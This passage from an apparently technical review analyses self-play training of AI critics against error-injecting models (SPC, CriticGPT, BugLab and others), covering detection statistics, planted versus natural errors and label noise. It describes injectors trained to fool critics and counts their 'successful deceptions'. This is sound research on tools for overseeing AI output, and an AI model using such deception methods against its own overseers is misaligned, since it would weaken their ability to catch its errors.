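| PRM800K, average | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
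| PRM800K, d′ | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| DeltaBench, d′ | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

On DeltaBench, the critic caught 64.0% of wrong steps before self-play and 52.8% after two rounds. Its average accuracy on wrong and correct steps still rose, because it accepted 22 points more of the correct steps. Critic-0, the critic before self-play, was only a little better than guessing, since it flagged 64% of wrong steps but also 54% of correct ones. Over the two rounds, d′, which measures how well the critic separates wrong steps from correct ones regardless of its flagging threshold, rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Critic-1, the critic after one round, caught 49% of wrong steps. It would have caught about 41% if it had become more cautious about flagging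 steps without discriminating any better.

Whether a user should prefer the later critic depends on how much missed errors and false flags each matter to them. At the DeltaBench rates, if 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, Critic-0 would miss 36 errors and flag 487 sound steps, while Critic-2 would miss 47 and flag 286. A user who has to read every flagged step would probably choose Critic-2, but one who can't accept a missed error might not, at least until they lowered its threshold for flagging a step.

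In the first round of training, the share of all steps that the critic flagged rose from 53% to 63% on PRM800K, which has short solutions, but fell from 59% to 40% on DeltaBench, which has long ones. The share then fell to 51% on PRM800K and ended at 42% on DeltaBench. One test set is therefore not enough to establish whether a checkpoint is strict or lenient.

These shifts also make progress appear to speed up when it slowed. The PRM800K average rises by 1.8 points in the first round and 3.0 in the second, but d′ rises by 0.21 and then by only 0.08. For a given d′, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold lies midway between the two bell curves. With that threshold, the three critics would score about 71.1%, 74.6% and 75.9%, gains of 3.5 and 1.3 points. By this estimate, the rest of the 3.0-point gain in the second round came from correcting Critic-1's tendency to flag too much.

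The second-round gain in d′ is also hard to distinguish from chance. If we assume each critic judged a separate sample, a difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.08 on PRM800K's 1,341 pairs and 0.09 on DeltaBench's 771. The first-round gains are two to three standard errors, and the second-round gains are about one. The gain over both rounds is more than three standard errors on each set, so Critic-2 almost certainly discriminates better than Critic-0 on these items.

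The same slowdown appears on ProcessBench. Chen and colleagues report accuracy for each of its four parts but do not separate wrong steps from correct ones, so d′ cannot be calculated. In the first round, accuracy rose by 4.0 points on grade-school problems and by 6.2 to 7.1 points on the three harder parts. In the second, it changed by +2.2, +0.5, +1.7 and −1.1 points. The fall was on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems on which all three critics score lowest.

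### How much the opponent's training mattered

Critic-1 learned from games against Sneaky-0, an injector that had only supervised training, so its 6.0-point gain on ProcessBench in that round did not come from the injector adapting to its critic. The gain shows that reinforcement learning on automatically confirmed errors can improve a critic even when the injector never changes.

Only Critic-2's training data includes errors from an updated injector. But Critic-2 was trained from Critic-0 rather than from Critic-1, and on 13,200 examples, about twice Critic-1's 6,400. Even if Critic-2's extra 0.9 points on ProcessBench are real, they might come from the additional data rather than from subtler errors. A fair control would be to train Critic-0 on 13,200 examples from Sneaky-0 alone.

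Some evidence suggests that self-play did more than restore ability lost when GPT-4 shortened the critiques. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the teacher model that wrote the original critiques, scores 75.2% on ProcessBench and 71.4% on PRM800K. Critic-0 scored lower than the teacher on both sets, but Critic-2 scores higher.

### The second round that made the critic worse

The first attempt at a second round, with Sneaky-1 playing Critic-1, lowered the ProcessBench score to 72.0%. A chart in the conference version of Chen and colleagues' paper shows a similar fall, from 75.0% to 71.6%, in the variant without paired critiques. Both falls are several times the sampling error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

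Chen and colleagues' explanation, that the game was too one-sided, has a plausible mechanism. Half of the critic's training data must be failures, and a critic that rarely fails supplies few of them. Critic-1's miss rate is 13.2%, compared with 32.5% for Critic-0, so collecting the same number of misses takes about two and a half times as many confirmed errors. Those misses are also more likely to be oddities, such as a correct step counted as an error because the solver happened not to finish the problem from it. Training heavily on such cases could well make a critic worse.

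Chen and colleagues' remedy was to go back to Critic-0 as Sneaky-1's opponent, which changed both the balance of the game and the source of the training data. In the successful run, Critic-0 wrote all of the critiques and was also the model they updated. The failed run mixed critiques by Critic-0 and Critic-1, so some of its data came from a different model than the one being updated, whichever checkpoint it started from. Offline reinforcement learning tends to work less well on such data, which might explain part of the fall. Keeping Critic-1 as the opponent but selecting the steps on which its four critiques disagree could test this, because it would balance the game without changing the mixture of models.

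SPC provides no example of a critic that improved further when self-play continued from an already improved checkpoint. The attempts that used Critic-1's own games lowered the score, and the successful second round restarted from Critic-0.

### The published win rates as a matrix

The conference version's charts also fill in more of the cross-round matrix than the paper's prose does.

| Miss rate, % | Sneaky-0 | Sneaky-1 | Sneaky-2 |
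|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | 20.6 | 32.5 | 30.3 |
| Critic-1 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Critic-2 | not published | not published | not published |

Four of these six rates also appear in the prose and match the chart. The other two, 12.1 and 14.8, appear only as labels on the bars.

The chart fits the invented matrix A, which shows general improvement, better than matrix B, which shows only adaptation to a new opponent. Critic-1 misses 12.1% of Sneaky-0's errors, compared with 20.6% for Critic-0. It also misses about half as many of Sneaky-2's errors as Critic-0 does, although it trained only on errors from Sneaky-0. However, the three injectors are closely related, because Chen and colleagues trained both later ones from Sneaky-0 and all three draw on the same five error types.

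No false-alarm rates are reported for these cells, so part of the drop might only reflect a lower threshold for flagging errors. The game uses problems from PRM800K's training set, so the PRM800K results are a reasonable guide. If false alarms in the game rose as they did there, from 32.2% to 40.6%, then d′ rose from about 1.28 to 1.41 on Sneaky-0's errors and from about 0.92 to 1.35 on Sneaky-1's. Critic-1 would still be better in both columns, but only slightly on Sneaky-0's errors.

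Sneaky-1's advantage over Sneaky-0 shrinks from 11.9 points against Critic-0 to 1.1 points against Critic-1. The injector seems to have learned mostly to exploit weaknesses that Critic-0 had and Critic-1 did not. If so, Sneaky-1's errors were not much subtler in general, which may be another reason why the critic improved so little in the second round.

Critic-0 missed a slightly smaller share of Sneaky-2's errors than of Sneaky-1's, but Sneaky-2's rewards would have been higher. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, the share of altered steps that were real errors rose from 21.5% for Sneaky-0 to 25.4% for Sneaky-1 and 33.6% for Sneaky-2. Multiplying this share by Critic-0's miss rate gives the number of successful deceptions per 100 attempts, which rose from 4.4 to 8.3 to 10.2. In the second round, the injector got better at introducing real errors but not at hiding them. Chen and colleagues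 also trained an injector without examples of failed attempts to break a solution. Only 12.1% of its altered steps were real errors, and 19.6% of those fooled Critic-0.

The missing bottom row matters most for judging the second round. It would show whether Critic-2 misses fewer of Sneaky-1's errors than Critic-1 does, and whether it can still catch errors from Sneaky-2, which no critic trained on. A row for the failed second-round critic would be just as informative. If that critic caught nearly all of Sneaky-1's errors while scoring 72.0% on ProcessBench, that would be good evidence that it had overfit to the game. Chen and colleagues have released training data and checkpoints, which should make it easier for others to fill some of these gaps by testing the checkpoints against each other.

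### Adversarially trained process reward models

Juneja and colleagues alternate between their players far more often than SPC does, and they give the critic wrong steps from both current and past injectors. Their design would suit tracking the critic's progress in detail, but they report its detection skill only at the end of training, and the appendices add no detection scores for earlier checkpoints. On part of PRM800K's test set, the finished critic beat their baselines on accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

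Juneja and colleagues show how the injector's errors changed on one problem. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The problem asks for the probability that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the injector miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it doubled every number instead of only the odd ones. After 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly but took a plain average of their probabilities and got 1/4. An odd first roll has probability 1/3 and an even one 2/3, so the right answer is 2/9. The last error is subtler than the first, but this is a single example that they selected, and it does not show whether the critic kept up with the injector.

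Juneja and colleagues mainly measure how well solvers perform with the critic's help. The critic checks each step as a solver writes it, and the solver can try a step up to five times. They report that solvers scored 3.4 points higher on average with this critic than with the strongest trained baseline, a critic built with a tree-search method called ReST-MCTS. The reported gain was 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of entrance-exam questions that differ from the training data.

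These figures do not match the paper's results table. Simple averages over its four solvers and five benchmarks give a gain of 2.3 points, not 3.4. The 5.2-point gap is on OlympiadBench, not JEEBench, where the gap is 3.1. For the solver Gemma-3-27B, the table lists averages of 85.2 with the new critic and 72.6 with the baseline. That 12.6-point gap cannot be right under any weighting, because the largest gap on a single benchmark is 6.4. Juneja and colleagues also cite the 72.6 as evidence that critics trained on fixed data lose their value with larger solvers, but the individual benchmark scores do not support this. The new critic does seem to have a real advantage on unfamiliar problems, but it is smaller than they claim. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, solvers did about 0.9 points worse with the new critic than with the baseline.

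It is also unclear which part of the method helps. Juneja and colleagues tested it without the entropy bonus, which keeps each player's output varied, and without their special optimiser. They did not test it without the archive of past injectors, so the archive's effect is unknown. A larger injector raised solver accuracy more than a larger critic did. They suggest that the larger injector exposes the critic to a wider range of errors.

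### The automatic check behind the labels

The program that labels altered steps first checks that each is close to the reference step but not a copy. The altered step must be between half and twice the length of the reference, with a text similarity between 0.5 and 0.9 and an edit distance (the share of the text that would have to change) of at most 0.35. The program then compares the algebra of the two steps, evaluates both at test points, and looks for illegal operations, unmet theorem conditions, inconsistent units and mismatched symbols.

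In the pens problem, a correct step can fail these comparisons if it uses a different method. One reference step computes 31 × 2 = 62 pens given out. A solver could instead write that 84 − 60 = 24 pens remain before the teacher takes 2. That value does not match the reference, so the step would fail a numerical comparison.

Other details raise doubts about how the program worked in practice. The written rule appears to require every check to find a fault before a step counts as incorrect. A plain arithmetic slip would not break a theorem's conditions or mix up units, so the working version was presumably looser. The subtle error in the die problem is also nearly twice as long as the reference step, so its edit distance must exceed 0.35 if measured as a share of the longer text. Under the published rule, the program should therefore have rejected the best example of what the injector learned.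 A human audit of a few hundred labels would show how much these problems matter.

Juneja and colleagues found that their critic repeatedly missed errors where a theorem was applied even though its conditions did not hold. In one case, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate with every term. They suspect that the injector is poor at producing such errors. The labelling program may also contribute, because it is hard to check automatically whether a theorem's conditions hold.

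### Why solver accuracy is indirect evidence

A better critic should usually raise solver accuracy, which matters to users. But accuracy can also change because of the critic's threshold, the solver, or the extra attempts that the critic triggers.

The threshold has a large effect because the two kinds of mistake have unequal costs during a search. If the critic rejects a sound step, the solver just writes another. If the critic accepts a wrong step, the solution will probably fail. Suppose a solver writes a correct step with probability q and keeps trying until the critic accepts one. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the chance that the accepted step is correct is

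q(1 − F) ÷ [q(1 − F) + (1 − q)(1 − H)]

With q = 0.8 and SPC's rates on PRM800K, this gives 91.3% for Critic-0, 94.5% for Critic-1 and 92.8% for Critic-2. Critic-1 scores highest because it flags the most, although Critic-2 has a higher d′ and a higher average. A developer who measured only solver accuracy could conclude that the second round made the critic worse.

There are also cases in which detection accuracy does not predict solver accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the older critic Math-Shepherd scored 50.0% on PRM800K, no better than guessing, but using it to guide Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 raised accuracy from 47.0% to 52.4%. SPC's critic raised it to 54.5%, so the gap between the two critics is much smaller here than on detection. Juneja and colleagues' critic was the best at detecting errors on PRM800K, but their solvers did slightly worse with it than with ReST-MCTS on MATH500,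 which draws on the same collection of competition problems.

Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. Chen and colleagues highlight a score of 23.3% on the AIME 2024 competition for a solver that combines SPC with a majority vote, compared with 16.7% for another critic with the same vote. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so these scores represent seven and five correct answers. With a stronger solver and no vote, SPC lowered the AIME score from 53.8% to 52.6%.

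The link is even weaker when the critic's verdicts train the solver. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a solver together with a critic that judges short slices of its reasoning. It has no error injector. The critic earns reward when its verdicts match whether the final answer was right, and when it distinguishes the solver's reasoning from reference solutions. The solver scored 58.6% on AIME 2024 with a fixed critic and 61.3% with a critic that trained alongside it. These scores are averages over 30 evaluations, so they are steadier than most AIME results. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic learning to detect subtler errors.

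However, the main results include no test of error detection, and another explanation fits them about as well. The solver scored 59.4% when the critic was trained only with the reward for agreeing with final answers, and 60.2% when the critic was trained only with the reward for recognising reference solutions. The second reward does not require the critic to find any errors, so some of the gain may have come from the solver learning to imitate the reference solutions.

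## Human-written and naturally occurring errors as the test

Chen and colleagues trained their critic on planted errors and tested it on errors that models had made while trying to solve problems. A developer could also test a critic on bugs that a programmer planted or bugs that programmers wrote by accident. These three kinds of error differ in difficulty and in how people came to know about them, even if all three could be called "real" errors. A critic can improve on one kind without improving on another.

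### Four sources of error

Errors planted by a model, or by a program that makes random edits, take little work to produce and check, because the developer knows where each one is and has the correct version to compare it with. A rising score means that the critic catches more of that injector's errors, but it may not catch more of the errors that occur in ordinary work. The builders also decide how hard the set is. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that models inserted into scientific papers, filters out errors that are invalid or too easy, which leaves 39% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those by GPT-5. A critic that finds 60% of the remaining errors could find a very different share of the errors in an unedited paper.

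Errors planted by a person don't have the injector's style, so they can show whether a critic's skill extends beyond the self-play game. People can also plant severe errors that take domain knowledge to notice. However, they can only plant errors they think of, and an error designed to be missed may differ from one made by accident.

A critic that will review human work should be tested on errors that people made unintentionally, and one that will review model output should be tested on errors that models made while trying to solve a task. The model errors go out of date as models change. Someone has to find both kinds of error before they can be used, and the easy ones are more likely to be found.

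A reader cannot always tell where a single error came from. In the pens example, a solver could leave out the teacher by accident, or an injector could do so on purpose, and the text might be identical. The two sources differ in which errors are common and in the text around them.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Unlike people, many injectors choose errors at random. In their work on bug detectors, Richter and Wehrheim describe a bug in which a programmer wrote the variable p1 instead of p2. An injector that picks a random variable from the same code would reproduce this bug less than 15% of the time. Many of its other choices would have the wrong type, which makes them easier to notice.

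A critic's score also depends on the mix of error types. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in 10 papers, spread evenly across categories, and finds that every system struggles with omissions. A critic that catches 90% of miscalculations and 30% of omissions would score 60% on an even mix of the two, but 42% on natural errors if four in five were omissions. Weighting each category by its natural frequency would correct the score, but according to the paper, nobody knows those frequencies for empirical research.

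Planted errors are also usually small and isolated. *FinVerBench* (2026) alters one figure at a time in company accounts, whereas someone who inflates revenue in real accounts may also adjust the costs to keep the profit margin plausible. A critic that only checks whether the totals agree could catch a single altered figure but miss these coordinated changes.

Editing can leave traces. If an injector changes "7 × 12 = 84" to "7 × 12 = 74" but leaves the last line as "84 − 62 = 22", the two lines contradict each other. A solver who believed the product was 74 would have written "74 − 62 = 12". Traces can also be more obvious. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports that models prompted to write realistic errors often wrote in the text that they were making a mistake.

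One way to check for traces of editing is to train a classifier to separate edited work from unedited work, but if all the edited items contain bugs, a classifier that is good at finding bugs will also succeed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by showing judges only items with bugs and asking them to predict whether each bug arose naturally or a model injected it.

### When flaws are rare

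Self-play usually mixes flawed and correct work in similar numbers, but in practice most work may be correct. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, cite an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that frequency, even a low false-alarm rate can ruin a critic's precision. If p is the share of items that are flawed, and H and F are again recall and the false-alarm rate, then

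precision = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

A critic with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has a precision of 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89, when half the items are flawed. When one item in 100 is flawed, 10,000 items include 100 flawed ones. The critic catches 80 of these but also flags 990 of the 9,900 correct items, so its precision is 80 ÷ 1,070, or about 0.07. When one item in 2,000 is flawed, its precision is about 0.004.

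If one item in 100 is flawed, perfect recall would raise this critic's precision only to 0.09. Halving its false-alarm rate would raise precision to 0.14. The critic would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of its flags to be correct.

A round of self-play can therefore raise a critic's score on a balanced test while making the critic less useful at its current threshold. If recall rises from 80% to 90% and false alarms rise from 10% to 15%, balanced accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%, and d′ rises too. But if only one item in 100 is flawed, precision falls from 7.5% to 5.7%. With the better discrimination, a stricter threshold could improve precision, but a developer who looks only at the balanced score has no reason to change the threshold.

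### What earlier bug detectors learned from planted bugs

This problem predates the use of large language models as critics. Around 2021, researchers trained small neural networks to flag bugs in single functions, mostly using artificial bugs because labelled real ones were scarce. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) compared two ways of planting a wrong operator. The weak method swapped in any operator at random. The strong method replaced an operator with another of the same kind, such as < with <=, following rules from mutation testing, which checks software tests by planting bugs.

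They trained one copy of the same detector on weak bugs and another on strong bugs. The detector trained on weak bugs scored 89.0% on new weak bugs but 53.9% on real bugs and their fixes, where guessing would give about 50%. The detector trained on strong bugs scored 73.4% on strong bugs and 59.7% on the real ones. Comparing each detector's score on the kind of bug it was trained on would therefore have favored the one that scored lower on real bugs. However, the real test had only 284 examples, and the 5.8-point difference is less than two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent.

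Richter and Wehrheim also trained a language model alongside the detector to inject bugs, choosing replacements likely to appear in the surrounding code. On variable misuse, where code uses the wrong variable, a detector trained only on this injector's bugs located 48.5% of the bugs in a synthetic test and 32.5% of 118 real ones. After training on two million more examples from a random injector, it located 85.1% of the synthetic bugs but only 24.5% of the real ones. The same extra training helped on real operator bugs, raising the share located from 43.3% to 48.2%.

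The following year, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev separated two causes of the gap. They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly planted variable misuse. The detector was nearly perfect on a test built the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub, recall fell by 56 points and precision by 7. When they added many correct functions to the test, precision fell to 3%. The kind of bug therefore mainly affected recall, while the rarity of bugs caused most of the loss of precision.

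To address this, they trained the detector in two phases, first on about 150,000 planted bugs of one type, then on 469 to 872 real bugs (depending on the type) among roughly 70,000 to 120,000 correct functions. The table gives precision and recall on real bugs at roughly their natural frequency.

| Training | Variable misuse: precision, % | Variable misuse: recall, % | Wrong operator: precision, % | Wrong operator: recall, % |
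|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the rare bugs were planted or real. Training on rare planted bugs made the detector report bugs less often, but training on real bugs at the same frequency gave higher precision and recall. The final detector caught only 46 of the 336 variable misuses, compared with 119 for the detector trained only on planted bugs, but it raised 25 false alarms instead of about 3,350.

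*Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022) then used about 33,000 real bug fixes in a similar second phase. The share of real bugs that the model located rose from 30.9% to 44.2%, while the share of planted bugs fell from 84.5% to 76.0%. Another version instead used random bugs planted in the functions where programmers had made real mistakes. This raised the share of real bugs located to only 32.6%, so most of the gain came from the real bugs themselves, not from the kind of code around them.

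Among five models trained only on planted bugs, the best and worst at locating planted bugs were also the best and worst at locating real ones. The two scores diverged when the training data changed, as it also does between rounds of self-play. The paper's results suggest a narrower conclusion than its claim that there is "clearly no correlation" between the scores when a model is fine-tuned on real fixes.

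### CriticGPT and bugs planted by people

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though nobody strictly enforced this. McAleese and colleagues updated that critic twice during data collection, so the process resembled a slow form of self-play with human injectors.

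"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tests CriticGPT on two sets of bugs. The first contains inserted bugs held out of training. The second contains bugs in ordinary ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low, with an explanation. These are natural model errors, but a person had already caught every one. They were less severe than the inserted bugs, and contractors found them easier to catch.

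On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both results round to 63%, but the paper's abstract gives the comparison with humans, while OpenAI's announcement gives the one with ChatGPT. The published intervals, 60.5–65.1% and 59.6–65.8%, are 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error each way. The usual 95% intervals would be roughly twice as wide but still exclude 50%.

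CriticGPT's smaller lead over humans on natural bugs doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at finding them. People had already caught these bugs, so the set favours human reviewers. Preference depends on a critique's style and accuracy as well as on whether it finds the bug.

McAleese and colleagues give more direct evidence that training on inserted bugs narrowed the range of errors the critic reported. They report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Without a search procedure that lengthened its critiques, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. The researchers attribute this partly to CriticGPT being more conservative and partly to ChatGPT having had more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with similar training. Training on inserted bugs therefore carried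 over to natural ones, but the score on inserted bugs exaggerated CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT.

### Recent comparisons of planted and natural errors

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) makes the most controlled comparison of natural and planted bugs. It tests reviewers of RTL, the code that describes how a chip behaves. Twelve models reviewed 42 designs, once with a bug that a language model had made and once with a planted change to one operator. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They rejected correct designs 22% and 21% of the time, as expected, because the correct versions were the same in both conditions. The difference in misses is statistically significant, but all twelve models reviewed the same 42 pairs of bugs, so the evidence is weaker than 504 independent cases would be.

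*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap for five models that review code changes. F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066 on the samples that contained only real code changes. We can't attribute the whole drop to a failure to recognise natural bugs, because the comparison changes much more than the origin of the bug. The planted bugs had a median size of five lines, came one at a time and took familiar forms, and the paper says that real bugs share none of these properties. The models also did much worse on large changes in general, and F1 depends on how common flaws are.

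Neither paper seems to have trained its reviewers on planted errors. Wu and colleagues did this with three small models. They planted errors in a fifth of the correct solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. After each error, they added a sentence admitting the mistake and then the right step. They then tested whether the trained models recognised new planted errors and natural errors made by a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

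On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, and Qwen2.5 recognised 100% and 78%. Unfamiliar errors can't explain Gemma-3's gap, because for 99% of the natural multiplication errors sampled from Gemma-3, the injector produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries.

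Wu and colleagues suggest that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones do not. A random injector can put a wrong digit in a step the model would easily have got right. A natural error occurs where the model is already prone to the mistake, so a critic built from the same model may accept it. A critic from a different model family might do better, for the same reason that DeepSeek-R1 was better at finding other models' errors than its own.

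Some comparisons between models can still hold when errors are planted. *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, which tests fixers, finds that GPT-5.1-Codex passes the most unit tests but makes the least precise edits, both on the benchmark's own bugs and on a second collection. But this is weak evidence about natural errors, because the paper describes the second collection as synthetic in one place and as drawn from real fixes in another.

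### Errors that nobody noticed

A natural test set usually counts work as correct if nobody has found an error in it. When a better critic finds an error that everyone else missed, the test records a false alarm. Let u be the share of supposedly correct items that contain an unnoticed error, G the share of those that the critic flags, and F its false-alarm rate on items that really are correct. Then

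measured false-alarm rate = (1 − u)F + uG

Suppose 100 of 1,000 "correct" items contain unnoticed errors. The round-1 critic flags 40 of them and 10% of the other 900, so its measured false-alarm rate is 13.0%. The round-2 critic flags 80 of them and only 8% of the other 900. It catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms, but its measured false-alarm rate rises to 15.2%.

Unnoticed errors seem common enough for this to matter. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers checked the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may come from critiques persuading the reviewers,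 but probably not all of it.

Planted sets have the same problem when the original work already contains errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors in copies of scientific papers and uses the unaltered copies to measure false positives. But *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Reviewers confirmed 263 of 316 flags, or 83%. If that rate holds across all the flags, an average paper contains nearly four genuine errors that the checker can find, though many may be minor. A critic should not lose points for reporting them in an unaltered copy.

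### Finding better labels

Developers can use later bug fixes as labels. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) traces each confirmed and fixed bug back to the code change that introduced it. This gives natural errors without having experts inspect everything, but it includes only bugs that someone noticed. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs people found before the change was merged into the main code, and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. Bugs that took people longer to find seem harder for the reviewer too, so its recall on bugs that nobody has found yet is probably lower still. Recent code also looks cleaner than it is, because people have had less time to find and fix its bugs.

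Executable tests do not depend on anyone noticing the error by reading, but they cover only the behaviour they exercise, and the tests themselves can be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one code generator. An audit traced all these apparent misses to three faulty test items. On the remaining items, nine of the twelve models missed none.

A critic can also look worse when judged by tests than by human ratings. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them choose.

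Some benchmarks give a reviewer credit for valid comments that are missing from the answer key, instead of counting them as false alarms. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures how often a reviewer finds a known defect (about a third of the time for the best systems) and, separately, what share of its comments are useful. But the judges are language models, and they may accept a plausible comment that is wrong.

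Expert adjudication, in which people check a critic's flags on supposedly correct items, is the most direct remedy, but its results depend on what counts as an error. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev ran their detectors on current open-source code and had two team members judge 100 warnings for each type of bug. For variable misuse, 50 were real bugs and 10 were less serious code quality problems. All of them were still in the latest version of the code, so a test based on past fixes would have counted those functions as correct. For wrong operators, only 6 were bugs, but 80 were quality problems. The detector's precision on this sample is 6% if only bugs count and 86% if quality problems count too.

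Adjudication can also favour whichever critic the experts check. If they review only the newest critic's flags, they will reclassify some of its apparent false alarms as correct detections, while older critics' valid flags still count as mistakes. To compare rounds fairly, experts should judge flags from all checkpoints together, without knowing which checkpoint raised them. They should also inspect a random sample of items that no checkpoint flagged, or errors that every critic missed will stay labelled as correct.

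## Bug-injection self-play tested on real code errors

Most researchers who train an injector on code have trained a fixer or a test writer against it. The exception is BugLab, the oldest system described here, which trains a critic. Its developers scored that critic on real bugs only at the end of training. Later researchers published scores from throughout training, but these measure how well a model repairs or writes code.

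### BugLab, a critic that also repairs

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) trains two small neural networks on Python functions. The injector (called the "selector" in the paper) makes one small change from a fixed list. It can use the wrong variable, swap two arguments of a function call, use the wrong operator, or change a common value such as 0 or True. The critic (the "detector") either points to a location and proposes a repair or declares the function free of bugs. For each function, the injector plants up to five bugs, and the critic trains on these and on the original. The injector then trains to prefer whichever bug the critic handled worst. Both networks train in parallel, so there are no separate rounds.

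To test the critic on natural errors, Allamanis and colleagues searched the histories of 285,000 Python packages for commits that reversed one of the listed changes and altered nothing else in the file. One of the researchers read about 9,000 candidates and rejected those that did not look like bug fixes. The resulting set, PyPIBugs, contains 2,374 bugs that programmers made by accident. Each has a form that the injector could have produced, so the set does not measure how well the critic handles other kinds of bug.

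The table gives results for the graph neural network, the better of the two network designs. "Fixed code" means the same functions after programmers repaired them. The last column summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect critic would score 1.

| Source of the training bugs | Real bugs located and repaired, % | Real bugs located, % | Fixed code accepted, % | Area under precision–recall curve |
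|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed set | 20.0 | 28.4 | 17.8 | 0.087 |
| Random, constantly renewed | 21.2 | 27.0 | 47.5 | 0.108 |
| Trained injector | 24.2 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 0.160 |
| Trained injector, plus rewritten code | 26.4 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 0.187 |

Allamanis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 30%, which matches the relative gain from 20.0% to 26.4%. The trained injector accounts for only part of this gain, because the best critic also got new bugs throughout training and saw extra versions of the code with renamed variables and other harmless changes. The second and third rows isolate the injector's effect better, since both critics got new bugs throughout training. The trained injector adds 3.0 points there and 3.4 points in the other network design, a transformer. Each gain is between two and three standard errors if we treat the scores as independent.

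This gain barely appears on planted bugs. On a set of about 760,000 functions, most of them with random bugs, the critic trained against the injector scored 69.6%, and the critic trained on random bugs that were renewed during training scored 69.4%.

Part of the gain on real bugs came from flagging more code. The critic trained against the injector accepted 32.9% of the fixed functions, compared with 47.5% for the critic trained on renewed random bugs. The area under the precision–recall curve also rose from 0.108 to 0.160, so the critic seems to have become better at telling buggy code from sound code too.

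Even so, when Allamanis and colleagues checked 1,000 of the critic's warnings about popular packages, they found only 19 real bugs. They reported 11 of these to the projects, which had accepted 6 fixes by the time of publication. The critic's precision was 74% on a test with equal numbers of wrong-variable bugs and clean functions, so the rarity of bugs in published code explains much of its lower precision on the packages.

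The injector probably caused some of the false alarms. BugLab doesn't test the altered code, so the injector could earn credit for a change that didn't affect what the code does. For example, Python's "find" function returns −1 when it can't find a piece of text, and it never returns anything lower. Checking for "−1 or less" therefore works just as well as checking for "exactly −1", but the critic often reported "−1 or less" as a bug.

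Allamanis and colleagues do not report how the critic's score on real bugs changed during training, but they did track the injector. They saved a copy of it every 24 hours and had one fixed critic, from a different training run, judge 10,000 bugs from each copy, which fills in one row of a cross-round matrix. This critic located and repaired 64.2% of the bugs from the copy saved after half a day and 60.5% of those from the copy saved after six and a half days.

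For most of that time, the injector was making bugs harder to repair but not much harder to find. Between the first copy and the one saved after five and a half days, the share of bugs located fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, with a dip in between, while accuracy at choosing the repair fell from 72.1% to 68.6%. With the final copy, the share located dropped to 78.7% and repair accuracy rose to 72.4%. The combined score alone does not show that the injector had made bugs little harder to find until the last day.

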